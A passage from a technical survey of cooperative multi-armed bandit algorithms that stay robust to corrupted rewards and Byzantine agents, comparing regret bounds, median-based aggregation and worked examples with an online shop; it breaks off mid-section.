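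They could remove the factor K if the learner knew any one of C, the smallest gap Δ, or the best arm's mean, but they left open the case where it knows none of these. Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, removed the factor in that case. For a single learner, their bound is of order C + K/Δ.

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) introduces BARBAT, which makes a simpler change to BARBAR by fixing the length of every epoch in advance, so that each is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before. Arms that look bad get the same number of pulls as in BARBAR, and the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch gets all the remaining rounds. An adversary who uses corruption C to spoil a whole epoch of C rounds can now mislead the learner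 for at most 14/3 · C rounds in the next epoch, however many arms there are.

The favoured arm may be a bad one, and the learner would then pull it very often. BARBAT reduces this risk by requiring more certainty in later, longer epochs. Its regret is of order C + Σ_k log²(T)/Δ_k, plus a term that does not grow with T. Hu and Chen note that follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms already had bounds of order C + Σ_k log(T)/Δ_k. But those algorithms have to solve an optimisation problem in every round and are hard to divide among several agents.

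### Corruption in a group of honest agents

Liu and colleagues were the first to study corrupted rewards in a cooperating group. Their algorithm divides the arms among M agents, so that each explores about K/M arms, as in the sticky-set scheme. Every agent also receives the arm that currently looks best. At the end of each epoch, the agents send their averages to a leader, who decides which arms look good or bad and reassigns them. The agents still pull the bad-looking arms some of the time, and the leader can reactivate them.

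The paper gives a regret bound of order MC + K/Δ for the whole group, or C + K/(MΔ) per agent. The agents therefore share the regret from exploration, but each can still lose as much to corruption as a lone learner facing the entire budget.

The division of labour makes the group vulnerable because, for most arms, the leader relies on the rewards of a single agent. If the adversary inflates a bad arm's rewards for that agent, the leader may recommend the arm to all M agents, and they all suffer the loss.

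*Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents DRAA, an algorithm in which every agent explores every arm available to it. At the end of each epoch, the agents broadcast their total rewards and the probabilities with which they chose each arm. Each agent then combines all the results into a weighted average. To shift this average as far as before, the adversary has to corrupt the rewards of all the agents who explore the arm, which takes M times as much corruption if all M agents explore it. The epochs have fixed lengths, as in BARBAT, so the adversary cannot prolong the damage.

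DRAA also works when agents have different sets of arms. If at least m of the M agents share each arm, the corruption term for the group is of order (M/m)C. With 20 servers and a product that only two of them sell, this is 10C. When all agents have the same arms, m equals M, and the term falls to order C for the group, or C/M per agent.

Hu and Chen's MA-BARBAT extends BARBAT to groups. It also has a corruption term of C/M per agent, but it improves the exploration term by replacing K/Δ with Σ_k 1/Δ_k, which can be much smaller because it uses each arm's own gap instead of the smallest gap for every arm. The table compares the three algorithms when all agents have the same arms, omitting logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with T.

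| Algorithm | Regret as stated | Regret per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-based algorithm (2021) | MC + K/Δ for the group | C + K/(MΔ) |
| DRAA (2024) | C + K/Δ for the group | C/M + K/(MΔ) |
| MA-BARBAT (2025) | C/M + Σ_k 1/(MΔ_k) per agent | C/M + Σ_k 1/(MΔ_k) |

Hu and Chen's comparison lists a bound for the whole group, MC, for the leader-based algorithm, but per-agent bounds of C/M for the other two. The improvement is a factor of M, not M² as the comparison suggests. For 20 servers and a budget of 10,000, the corruption term falls from 10,000 per server to 500, ignoring constants. The lower bound of C/(2M) leaves little room for further improvement. All three algorithms assume that any agent can message any other, while DeMABAR, which also builds on BARBAR, works in networks where agents hear only from their neighbours.

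C counts the corruption of all the agents together, so a corruption term of C/M does not mean that cooperation weakens every attack. If the adversary corrupts the rewards of each of 20 servers by a total of 500, C is 10,000 and each server can lose about 500, the same as if it had faced its share alone. Cooperation helps when the adversary concentrates on a few servers, because the group can use the genuine rewards of the others to limit those servers' losses. If the adversary can keep corrupting a fixed share of everyone's rewards, C grows in proportion to T, and so does each agent's worst-case regret, however many agents cooperate.

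## Why an honest majority changes what is possible

The bounds for corrupted rewards seem too weak to help a group with Byzantine agents. Suppose a share α of the M agents are Byzantine and report false rewards in every one of the T rounds. Liu and colleagues measure corruption as a total, C, summed over all agents and rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each Byzantine agent can add up to T to this total, and together they can bring C to about αMT. The best algorithms for corrupted rewards, such as the one by Ghaffari and colleagues, have a corruption term of C/M per agent, which here is αT. If 30% of the agents are Byzantine, that is 300,000 lost clicks in a million visitors, ignoring constants. A server that showed everyone the worse product would lose only 100,000, so any algorithm would satisfy the bound.

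A loss of order C is unavoidable in the corrupted-rewards model, so a better algorithm for that model would not solve this problem. Yet Mitra and colleagues prove that each honest agent's regret can grow as slowly as √T, as long as α is below one half. They attribute this to the clean information that the server receives from the honest agents in every round, even though it does not know which agents are honest.

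The two results are compatible because C measures how much the adversary alters, but not whose rewards it alters. Take ten agents and α = 0.3. In one attack, the same three agents report false rewards throughout, so the other seven agents' averages contain no false rewards. In another, the adversary chooses three agents anew in each round and corrupts their rewards. About 30% of every agent's rewards are then false, so all ten averages are wrong and comparing them does not help. Both attacks can use a budget of 0.3 × 10 × T, so a bound stated in terms of C has to cover both. The argument for the loss of order C also uses an adversary that falsifies every agent's rewards for a time, which Byzantine agents cannot do.

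### How far liars can move a median

Suppose each honest agent averages s rewards from an arm with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its average is typically within about σ/√s of μ and, for large s, is roughly normally distributed. The Byzantine agents all report very high numbers to make the arm look better than it is. The server takes the median of the M reports.

Half of the reports are below the median. The liars are all above it, so those M/2 reports come from honest agents. There are (1 − α)M honest reports in total, which puts the median at the quantile

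(M/2) / ((1 − α)M) = 1/(2(1 − α))

of the honest reports. In a large group, the median is therefore too high by about

Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − α))) · σ/√s,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a quantile of the standard normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, prove that this quantile is the furthest that a share α of arbitrary values can push a median upwards, and the same holds in the other direction.

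For α = 0.3, the median is at the 71st percentile of the honest reports, or 0.57 standard deviations above their mean. With σ = 1, the shift is about 0.057 when s = 100 and about 0.0057 when s = 10,000. The liars cannot increase this shift, even by reporting a million every time. The honest reports move closer together as s grows, and the median cannot leave their range while honest agents are in the majority.

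In the online shop, σ is about 0.5 for each product. Liars can push A's median down and B's up, which changes the difference between them by twice the shift. After 100 showings of each product per agent, this change is about 0.057, less than the true gap of 0.1. In a very large group, the medians would rank the products correctly from about 32 showings onwards.

This also explains the √T. After t rounds, liars can hide only gaps of order α/√t, so an agent they mislead loses about that much per round. Over T rounds, these losses add up to order α√T. With α = 0.3 and a million visitors, α√T is 300, compared with 300,000 for αT. The bound of Mitra and colleagues for each honest agent is of order (α + 1/√M)√(dT), which adds this term to the usual one for cooperating learners.

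The shift grows as α approaches one half. The table gives the size of the shift and how many times each product must be shown before a very large group would rank A and B correctly.

| Byzantine fraction α | Shift of the median, in units of σ/√s | Showings of each product per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 93 |
| 0.45 | 1.34 | 177 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 421 |

Mitra and colleagues bound the median's error by a constant times (α + 1/√M)σ/√s, ignoring logarithmic factors, and state this for every α below one half. No single constant works over that whole range, because the exact shift has no upper limit as α approaches one half. The bound holds only if α stays a fixed distance below one half or the constant depends on that distance. This matters little in practice, since the shift grows slowly. If 49 of 100 agents are Byzantine, the median is the average of the two highest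 honest reports, and even those converge to μ as s grows.

### The same lies in a single stream

Now suppose that one learner receives a single stream of rewards, with σ = 1, and that 30% of them are false. The same formula for the median now applies to individual rewards, whose spread does not shrink. The median is about 0.57 too high after 100 rewards and remains so after 10,000.

No other estimator can remove this kind of error. Altschuler and colleagues give an example in which an arm's true rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If 30% of observations are false, the adversary can place them just outside that range, making the observed rewards evenly spread between −1.43 and 1.43. The true rewards could then be centred anywhere between −0.43 and 0.43, with false rewards filling the rest of the observed range. A learner can therefore be sure of finding the better of two arms only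 if the gap between them is larger than the sum of the unavoidable errors in estimating each. In a group with an honest majority, the errors shrink as each agent collects more rewards, so the group can eventually detect any gap.

The same contrast appears in a problem that Qiao and Valiant introduced in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017). Many users each supply a batch of m samples from the same distribution, and a share η of the batches may be false. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, explain why it helps to know which samples came from the same user. A learner that pools all the samples cannot guarantee an error below η, however much data it has, but one that keeps the batches separate can reduce the error to order η/√m.

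Suppose a server has to decide whether a product's click rate is 0.55 or 0.45. The two cases differ in only one showing out of ten, so an adversary who can falsify one reward in eleven can make them look identical. If the server instead receives each agent's number of clicks in 100 showings, the honest counts are around 55 in one case and around 45 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5, and the two distributions overlap much less. In general, an adversary who controls a share α of the agents can disguise one distribution as another only if α/(1 − α) is at least the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. This distance is about 0.68 for batches of 100 showings, so the adversary needs about 41% of the agents, and for batches of 400 it needs about 49%. Because the distance cannot exceed 1, the required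 share approaches one half as the batches get longer but never exceeds it.

Adding agents does not make up for short batches, because Qiao and Valiant's lower bound on the error, of order η/√m, holds even with infinitely many batches. With enough samples per batch, however, a learner can tolerate a large minority of false batches. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) presents an efficient algorithm that works for any share below one half. In simulations with up to 49% false batches, it was nearly as accurate as a method given the identity of the false batches.

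Supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict labels from examples, has the same divide. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, start from Kearns and Li's result that if an adversary modifies each training example with probability α, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α), even with unlimited data. For α = 0.3, that is 43%. Konstantinov and colleagues show that if the adversary instead controls a fixed minority of the data sources, the learner can get as close as it likes to the best possible error by collecting more examples from each source.

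The method of Konstantinov and colleagues compares the sources and keeps those whose data resemble the data of at least half of the others. They also prove that if a learner instead merges all the sources into one dataset and applies a single-source method, the adversary can keep the learner's error from vanishing, even though the false data still come from the same few sources. Bandit learners face the same risk when a server pools all the agents' rewards without recording who sent them, because this turns a problem with Byzantine agents back into one with corrupted rewards.

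### Why the limit is one half and not one third

Byzantine generals need a loyal majority of more than two thirds because they must all reach the same decision using only each other's messages. Bandit learners have the easier task of learning a fact about the environment. Every honest agent measures A's click rate separately, so the honest reports gather around the same value without any negotiation. With a single server, Byzantine agents also cannot equivocate, and all honest agents follow the server's decision. In a network, two honest agents may end up with different estimates but can still make the same choice. If one estimates A's click rate at 0.54 and the other at 0.56, and both estimate B's near 0.45, they will both choose A.

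With half of the agents Byzantine, even this easier task becomes impossible for a server that relies on reports alone. Suppose that five of ten agents are Byzantine and behave exactly as honest agents would in a shop where the click rates are swapped. Five agents report click rates of about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and the other five report the reverse. The server would receive the same set of reports if B were the better product and the honest and Byzantine agents swapped roles. Whatever the server does, in one of the two shops it loses at least 0.05 clicks per visitor on average, or at least 50,000 clicks per million visitors for each honest agent that follows it.

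### When most agents are Byzantine

When more than half of the agents are Byzantine, the outcome depends on whether the learner chooses its own arms. An agent that does can ignore the others and work alone, with regret of order √(dT). It loses the benefit of cooperation, but the Byzantine agents cannot make its regret linear.

A server that chooses the arms itself may not have this option. An advertising platform, for example, may depend entirely on users' feedback to learn which advertisements they like. Such a platform has no rewards of its own to fall back on, so if most of the feedback is false, its regret can grow in proportion to T. To avoid this, it would need another source of genuine rewards, such as a small panel of trusted users.

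An honest agent in the minority may still benefit from the others' reports if it tests them, as users do in the model of Awerbuch and Kleinberg. Suppose the agent knows that at least 30% of the group is honest. At most three separate groups of that size can each agree on a best arm, so the agent has at most three candidates to test, even if there are a thousand arms. A majority vote among the reports could pick the wrong candidate every time. The agent can use its own rewards to find the right one, but the tests take some rounds.

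### What the server has to know about α

The server can compute a median without α, but it needs α to decide when to eliminate an arm. Without a bound on how far the Byzantine agents could have moved the medians, it cannot determine whether an arm that looks worse really is worse. The learner of Konstantinov and colleagues works without α, but it only has to produce one good predictor, not bound that predictor's error.

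Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, show how large this difference is. They consider n observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, of which a share ε may come from any other distribution. If ε is known, the best confidence interval for the mean has a width of order 1/√n + ε. If it is unknown, the best possible width is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

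The first term remains even when no observation is false. Halving it takes n⁴ observations instead of n, so a statistician with a thousand would need a trillion. If ε were known to be zero, four thousand would be enough. Estimating ε from the data does not solve the problem, because false observations can imitate genuine ones. Data that look clean may still contain a few per cent of false observations that have shifted the apparent mean.

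In the bandit setting, each agent's report counts as one observation, so n is the number of agents, M, and the widths are in units of σ/√s. All the intervals therefore still shrink as agents collect more rewards. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025), which covers counts such as clicks in m showings, gives a similar reason to expect an extra factor of 1/√m when ε is unknown.

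A server with a reasonable upper bound on α can usually do better by treating the bound as the true value. Luo and Gao's interval for unknown ε assumes only that ε is at most 5%. With a million clean observations, their formula gives a 95% interval about 0.9 standard deviations wide. Their interval for known ε, with ε set to 5%, is about 0.26 standard deviations wide and is also valid for every smaller ε. The interval for unknown ε becomes the narrower of the two only with more than 10⁴⁰ observations.

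If agents report vectors of d numbers, as in a linear bandit, not knowing ε also makes the computation harder. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* that an efficient algorithm can estimate the mean vector at the optimal rate without knowing ε. But they also give evidence that, for a broad class of algorithms, finding a small confidence set for that vector requires a number of samples that grows as a power of d, with a larger exponent for smaller sets.

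In the algorithm of Mitra and colleagues, the elimination threshold is proportional to 1 + α√M, so a loose upper bound on α can add many pulls. With 100 agents, the threshold is 1.5 units if the server assumes that 5% are Byzantine and 4 units if it assumes 30%, and the server needs about seven times as many pulls to eliminate the same arm at 30%. If the assumed value is too low, the Byzantine agents may be able to push the best arm's estimate below the threshold, and the server then eliminates that arm permanently.

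Some aggregation rules need the number of Byzantine agents even to compute an estimate. A trimmed mean, for example, has to discard a fixed number of reports at each end. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, study what happens when this number is wrong. Their setting is federated learning, in which many devices train one model through a server, but their result on aggregation applies to any set of reports. They measure the squared distance between the server's result and the average honest report, relative to the variance of the honest reports. If B of M agents are Byzantine and the server prepares for B̂ ≥ B, the best worst-case guarantee is proportional to

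B̂/(M − B − B̂).

With 20 agents, 2 of them Byzantine, this is 0.125 if the server prepares for 2 Byzantine agents and 1 if it prepares for 9. Preparing for 9 therefore makes the worst-case squared error about eight times as large, up to constants. But the honest reports get closer together as the agents collect more rewards, so even the larger error shrinks towards zero.

Chen and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large if B̂ is too small. Click rates limit the error because every report must be between 0 and 1, but it can still be permanent. Suppose that 4 of 20 agents are Byzantine and report 0 for A and 1 for B, while the server discards only the two highest and two lowest reports for each product. Two false reports and 14 honest ones remain for each product, and the averages are about 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B. The server therefore ranks B, the worse product, above A.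 Longer phases do not correct the mistake, because the two remaining false reports have the same weight however many visitors the honest agents have served.

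## Robust averaging by a central server

Mitra and colleagues used the median over agents to build a complete algorithm for linear bandits, RCLB (Robust Collaborative Phased Elimination for Linear Bandits). As before, an arm with vector a has mean reward ⟨θ*, a⟩, and each observed reward also contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1.

### The steps of RCLB

In phase ℓ, the target precision is ε = 2^(−ℓ). The phase goes as follows:

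1. The server selects a few of the active arms for the agents to pull and sets the share π(a) of the pulls that each one gets.
2. It plans about π(a) · d/ε² pulls of arm a, times a logarithmic factor, and divides them equally among the M agents.
3. Each honest agent fits θ* to its own rewards by least squares and sends its estimate to the server. Byzantine agents send any vectors they like.
4. For every active arm, including those that nobody pulled, the server uses each agent's estimate to predict the arm's reward. It then takes the median of the M predictions.
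5. The server eliminates every arm whose median is more than 2γ below the highest one, where γ is a constant times (1 + α√M)ε.

The shares in step 1 come from G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest uncertainty in any arm's predicted reward. Suppose that d = 2, every arm is a vector of length 1, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are among the arms. If an agent splits n pulls equally between these two, its prediction for any arm has a variance of 2/n. The agents can therefore rank a thousand products by showing only two of them. In general, the best design gives a variance of d/n for the most uncertain arm. The server uses a design with at most twice that variance, because such a design is quick to compute and needs few arms.

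The factor (1 + α√M) in step 5 accounts for both random noise and false reports. Each agent makes only 1/M of the planned pulls, so its predictions have a standard deviation of about √M · ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The median of M such predictions has an error of at most about (α + 1/√M) times this standard deviation, which equals (1 + α√M)ε.

### What the regret bound means for large groups

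A phase with precision ε takes each agent about d/(Mε²) rounds, and any arm that is still active has a gap of order γ at most. The phase therefore adds up to about

d/(Mε²) · (1 + α√M)ε = (1 + α√M) · d/(Mε)

to each honest agent's regret. This amount doubles from one phase to the next, so the last phase accounts for about half of the total. That phase cannot last longer than T rounds, which means that 1/ε is at most about √(MT/d). Each honest agent's regret is then at most of order

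(α + 1/√M)√(dT).

A lone learner's regret is of order √(dT), so the factor in brackets is the fraction of that regret that remains when the agents cooperate. If α = 0.1, this factor is 0.2 with 100 agents and 0.11 with 10,000. Without Byzantine agents, it would be 0.1 and 0.01. Once M exceeds 1/α² (100 in this example), the α term is the larger one, and adding more agents does little to reduce regret.

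### Why the server takes a median for each arm

A more obvious approach would be to combine the agents' vectors into one robust estimate of θ* and use it to predict every arm's reward. Mitra and colleagues avoided this because an estimate of θ* can be wrong in d different directions. Even if the error in each direction is small, the length of the whole error vector is about √d times as large. A guarantee that limits only this length has to allow for the possibility that the entire error affects the arm in question. The regret bound becomes

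(α√(log(1/α)) + √(d/M))√(dT).

With d = 25 and M = 100, the term √(d/M) is 0.5, while the corresponding term in RCLB's bound is 0.1. RCLB avoids the extra √d because a predicted reward is a single number, and only the error in that number matters.

The server could also take the median of the agents' average rewards for each arm they pulled, and then fit θ* to those medians. In an ordinary least-squares fit, independent errors partly cancel out. The errors in these medians may not be independent, since Byzantine agents can coordinate their lies about different arms, so the bound has to cover the case where the errors all add up. This again makes the bound worse by a factor of √d. But both comparisons are between upper bounds, and the alternatives may perform better than their bounds.

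The median suits RCLB because each honest prediction is normally distributed around the true mean. If the noise is not normal and only its variance is bounded, the server needs a trimmed mean instead, and α in the regret bound becomes √α, which is 0.32 for α = 0.1. If rewards are non-linear, as in a click model that passes ⟨θ*, a⟩ through a curve to keep the click rate between 0 and 1, the algorithm of Mitra and colleagues has to estimate θ* first, so the extra factor of √d returns. It also requires α to be below about 0.28.

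### Why more agents cannot remove the α term

Mitra and colleagues prove that regret of order α√T is unavoidable, no matter how many agents there are. Their proof uses two problems with two arms each. Arm 1 has the same mean in both. Arm 2's mean is α/√T lower than arm 1's in the first problem and α/√T higher in the second.

Even after T pulls of arm 2, an honest agent's average has a sampling error of about 1/√T. When α is small, this error is much larger than the difference between the two problems, so honest records look almost the same in both. The Byzantine agents only have to hide the remaining difference. In each problem, they send records of a kind that would be more common in the other, and they can choose these records so that a randomly selected agent's record has exactly the same distribution in both.

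The server then behaves the same way in both problems, and each choice it makes is wrong in one of them, where it loses α/√T. Over T rounds, the losses in the two problems add up to α√T, so the loss in at least one of them is α√T/2 or more. With α = 0.1 and a million rounds, this lower bound is 50. Adding agents does not reduce it, because each one only supplies another record from the same distribution.

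The proof assumes that each agent is Byzantine with probability α, independently of the others, whereas RCLB's guarantee covers any fixed set of αM agents. The proof also applies only to algorithms in which all agents pull the same arm in each round. Letting each honest agent act on its own rewards, which it knows to be genuine, would probably help little, because an agent can seldom detect a difference as small as α/√T from T rewards.

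Mitra and colleagues give an upper bound containing the term α√(dT) and a lower bound containing α√T. These terms differ by a factor of √d, which is ten when d = 100, so the bounds are tight, as they claim, only if d is treated as a constant.

### Simulations and changing arms

Mitra and colleagues tested RCLB on 50 arms, each described by five numbers, and compared it with an ordinary phased elimination algorithm that took the mean of the predictions and did not widen its threshold. The Byzantine agents subtracted 5 from high rewards and added 5 to low ones before computing their estimates. With 10% Byzantine agents, the ordinary algorithm's regret grew in proportion to T. RCLB's regret grew more slowly than T and stayed close to that of the ordinary algorithm in a group without Byzantine agents. At α = 0.1, regret fell as the group grew, and agents in a group of 100 had much lower regret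 than agents working alone.

In a second attack, the Byzantine agents chose their vectors so that the average of all estimates was −θ*, which reverses the ranking of the arms. The ordinary algorithm failed again, but RCLB's regret still grew more slowly than T. The experiments did not include the attack from the lower-bound proof, in which Byzantine agents send believable records.

RCLB eliminates arms permanently, which makes sense only if the best arm stays the same. In a contextual bandit, the vectors that describe the arms change from round to round. For example, a shop may change its prices during the day, and the best product to show may change with them. Mitra and colleagues adapted their method to this case, assuming that all agents see the same vectors in each round and that Byzantine agents cannot influence those vectors.

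In each round, the server goes through a series of levels that require increasingly precise predictions, which are again medians over the agents. If its prediction for some arm is too uncertain for the current level, all agents pull that arm. Otherwise, the server sets aside the arms that look clearly worse in this round and moves to the next level. Once the remaining predictions are precise enough, the agents pull the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. The server keeps a separate record for each level, so that the rewards in a record do not influence which rounds the server adds to it.

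The contextual version has the same regret bound as RCLB but needs far more communication. RCLB's agents report once per phase, or roughly ten times each with 100 agents and a million rounds. In the contextual version, the server assigns every agent an arm and collects a reward from each in every round.

### Agents that choose from different options

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets the available arms differ between agents and between rounds. The motivating example is a recommendation system on many devices, each with its own user. In each round, the agents' sets of arms are drawn independently from the same distribution, which may change over time. The server cannot assign one arm to every agent, so each agent chooses its own arms using a version of UCB for linear bandits.

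At fixed intervals, each agent sends the server a matrix that summarises the arms it chose and a vector that combines those arms with their rewards. The server adds these to the agent's earlier totals. It then takes the geometric median of all the agents' matrices and the geometric median of their vectors. The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Like an ordinary median, it stays near the honest agents' points as long as those are in the majority. The server uses the two medians to estimate θ* and sends the estimate to the agents.

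The algorithm does not require α as an input. But its bound on regret per agent is of order dT^(3/4), with about √T exchanges between the agents and the server. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000. The slower rate arises because, after t rounds, the honest agents' totals differ by order √t by chance, and the bound allows for an error of that size in the geometric median even if every agent is honest. To compensate, the agents use confidence regions wider by a factor of order T^(1/4).

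An agent that is never under attack could do better alone, with regret of order d√T. But in this model an attacker may control an agent in some rounds but not others, and regret counts every round in which the agent is free. An agent attacked intermittently may have too little reliable experience of its own. Jadbabaie and colleagues show that without communication, the group's regret can be of order αMT.

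If the server knows that α is small, it can first average the agents' totals within random groups and then take the geometric median of the group averages. Regret per agent is then of order α^(1/4)T^(3/4) + √T, ignoring the dimension. This approaches √T slowly as α falls. With 1% Byzantine agents and a million rounds, the first term is still about 10,000. Jadbabaie and colleagues leave open whether T^(3/4) is the best possible rate. The contextual algorithm based on RCLB achieves √T, but only when all agents have the same options in each round.

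### When honest agents have different rewards

So far, a given arm vector has had the same mean reward for every honest agent. But if the shop's servers are in different cities, the same product may have a different click rate on each. Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin (2022), in *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks*, give each agent its own mean for each arm, equal to the arm's overall mean plus a random deviation that stays fixed. The agents have to find the arm with the highest overall mean. In one of the paper's examples, a base station uses reports from scattered devices to find the radio channel with the best average availability in its area.

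An honest agent cannot answer this question from its own rewards because they depend only on its own location. The honest reports also no longer converge to a single value, so false reports from Byzantine agents can remain hard to distinguish from honest ones.

Suppose that 30% of a large group is Byzantine. Among the honest servers, click rates are normally distributed around 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After s showings of a product, an honest server's average also has a sampling error of about 0.5/√s. The standard deviation of the honest reports is therefore

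√(0.1² + 0.25/s),

which never falls below 0.1. With α = 0.3, the liars can again change the difference between the two medians by twice 0.57 standard deviations:

| Showings of each product per server | Change if all servers have the same click rates | Change if click rates differ between servers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.127 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.115 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.113 |

The true gap between A and B is 0.1. The change in the last column is always larger than this, so the central server wrongly ranks B above A however many visitors there are. Adding agents helps only if it reduces the Byzantine share. With 20% Byzantine agents, the change would settle at about 0.064, which is less than the gap, so the server would eventually rank A above B.

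The central server can do somewhat better by subtracting each agent's average for B from its average for A and taking the median of the differences. If an agent's deviations for the two products are independent, they partly cancel, and the lasting change falls from 0.113 to 0.08. But if the gap is below 0.08, no rule can rank the products reliably, because the Byzantine agents can make the reports look just as they would if the click rates were swapped.

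Demirel and colleagues reduce the effect of local differences by averaging. Their algorithm, Fed-MoM-UCB, is a form of phased elimination in which the server divides the agents into random groups, averages the reports within each group and takes the median of the group averages. The groups have to be small, because one Byzantine agent can corrupt a group's average and more than half of the groups must contain no Byzantine agents. With 100 agents, 10 of them Byzantine, every group of ten could contain a Byzantine agent. With groups of four, at least 15 of the 25 contain none. Recruiting more agents increases the number of groups but not their safe size, so the local differences never average out completely.

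The guarantee therefore includes a permanent error margin, ω. If the local deviations have a spread of σ_c, each group has b members and at least a share η of the groups is free of liars, then

ω = 8σ_c · √(ln 2 · (4η − 1) / ((2η − 1)b)).

For α = 0.1 and groups of three, η is 0.7 and ω is about 8.2σ_c, where σ_c is how much click rates vary between servers. If σ_c is 0.01, ω is 0.082, and the algorithm will eventually eliminate B. If σ_c is 0.02, ω is 0.163, and the algorithm may keep both products to the end.

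Much of this margin comes from the constants in the analysis, although Demirel and colleagues call it unavoidable for a median of group averages. If the local deviations are normally distributed, liars making up 10% of a large group can change the difference between two plain medians by only about 0.28σ_c in the long run. The paper's weaker assumptions, however, allow skewed deviations, which can make a plain median wrong even without liars.

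The regret bound for Fed-MoM-UCB grows with log T, but this regret includes only losses beyond the margin, plus a penalty for communication. If ω is 0.163, showing product B adds nothing to this regret, although B's gap is 0.1. At the end, the algorithm uses all the remaining arms equally often, so if it keeps both products, it can lose about 50,000 clicks per million visitors while this regret hardly grows.

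### When each agent can try only some of the arms

Honest agents may also differ in which arms they can try. A robot may explore only part of a site, and a diner only some of a city's restaurants. *Exploiting Heterogeneity in Robust Federated Best-Arm Identification* (Mitra, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) divides the arms into separate sets and gives each set to a different group of agents. All agents in a group face the same mean rewards. The goal is to identify the best arm overall with a chosen level of confidence, regardless of the rewards lost along the way.

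If only one agent could pull the best arm, and that agent was Byzantine, nobody could find it. Each set of arms therefore needs a group of several agents. The Robust Fed-SEL algorithm assumes that each group has at most f Byzantine members and that the server knows f.

Each honest agent first works without communicating, eliminating arms from its own set until only one is left, and then reports that arm to the server. Because honest agents report only once they have enough data, the server does not have to distinguish an honest agent with a poor estimate from a Byzantine agent. The server waits for 2f + 1 reports from each group, then chooses the arm named in most of them as that group's candidate.

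Next, the server compares the candidates, using only estimates from the agents that named each one. Suppose that f = 2 and that four of the five reports from a group name product X. The fifth agent is almost certainly Byzantine, so at most one of the other four is. The server discards the highest and lowest of their four estimates and uses either of the remaining two, which must lie within the range of the honest estimates. The server requests more precise estimates until one candidate is clearly the best.

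Each group needs at least 3f + 1 agents, because f of them may never report and the server still has to receive 2f + 1 reports. The Byzantine generals problem requires the same proportion, but here it is required because Byzantine agents may stay silent. If every agent has to report something, 2f + 1 are enough. For ten sets of products with at most one Byzantine agent in each group, the shop would need 40 servers, or 30 if none can stay silent.

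The honest agents in a group measure the same means, so their estimates converge and no permanent error margin remains. Differences between the sets can also reduce communication, because an agent that has had to distinguish two nearly equal products has already measured the better one precisely. Mitra and colleagues show that, without Byzantine agents, one exchange with the server is enough if the candidates from different sets are far enough apart compared with the products within a set.

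### Replacing the trusted server

All these algorithms depend on a server that never fails or lies. Hu and colleagues note this reliance on a central coordinator in their review of earlier work. The server may also see sensitive data. In a private version of their algorithm, Jadbabaie and colleagues add random noise to the agents' summaries so that agents cannot learn about each other's users. The server has to add the noise, because an attacker who controls an agent could remove it. So all agents must trust the server with their original summaries.

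Xu and Klabjan (2024), in *Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, replace the server with a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and that nobody can alter afterwards. Some of the agents act as validators, which check and combine the reports. After an initial period of exploration, each round goes as follows:

1. Each honest agent chooses an arm by a version of UCB, and all agents send their average rewards to the validators.
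2. Each honest validator leaves out agents that have pulled some arm too rarely. For each arm, it then discards as many of the highest and lowest averages as there are Byzantine agents.
3. The validators agree on the remaining reports by exchanging signed messages, as in the signed version of the Byzantine generals problem, and average them.
4. A program on the blockchain checks the result. If it approves, the agents receive their rewards for the round, and otherwise they receive nothing.

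The paper gives a regret bound of order log T if at least two thirds of the agents are honest. With variants of the algorithm, a quarter is enough if the honest agents outnumber those that falsify averages and fewer than half of all agents disrupt the validators' agreement. This lower threshold is possible because honest validators can identify an agent that signs two contradictory messages and ignore its reports.

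The bounds also depend on an unusual system of payments. If a Byzantine agent's average enters the combined estimate, each honest agent loses an amount c and each Byzantine agent gains c. Xu and Klabjan intend this to encourage Byzantine agents to share information, so that the others can identify them sooner. But the payer has to know which agents are Byzantine, and with that knowledge the validators could exclude them. In the variant for an honest half, c depends on the distance between the estimate and an arm's true mean, so the payer also has to know the means that the agents are trying to learn.

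The design also loses much of the benefit of a server. The agents must reach a signed agreement in every round, whereas RCLB needs a few exchanges in total, and the bound on each honest agent's regret does not shrink as the group grows. Byzantine agents can also make the honest agents lose their rewards for a round by preventing an agreement, which they could not do with a trusted server.

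## Filtering neighbours' reports in a network without a server

Without a server, each honest agent can collect its neighbours' reports, combine them with a robust rule and choose its own arms. Zhu and colleagues do this with a version of UCB1. They prove that an honest agent's regret bound is never worse than that of an agent running UCB1 alone, whatever the shape of the network and whatever the Byzantine agents send.

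### Two filters and a confidence bound

After every round, each agent tells its neighbours how often it has pulled each arm and what average reward it received. An honest agent then handles the reports on each arm separately:

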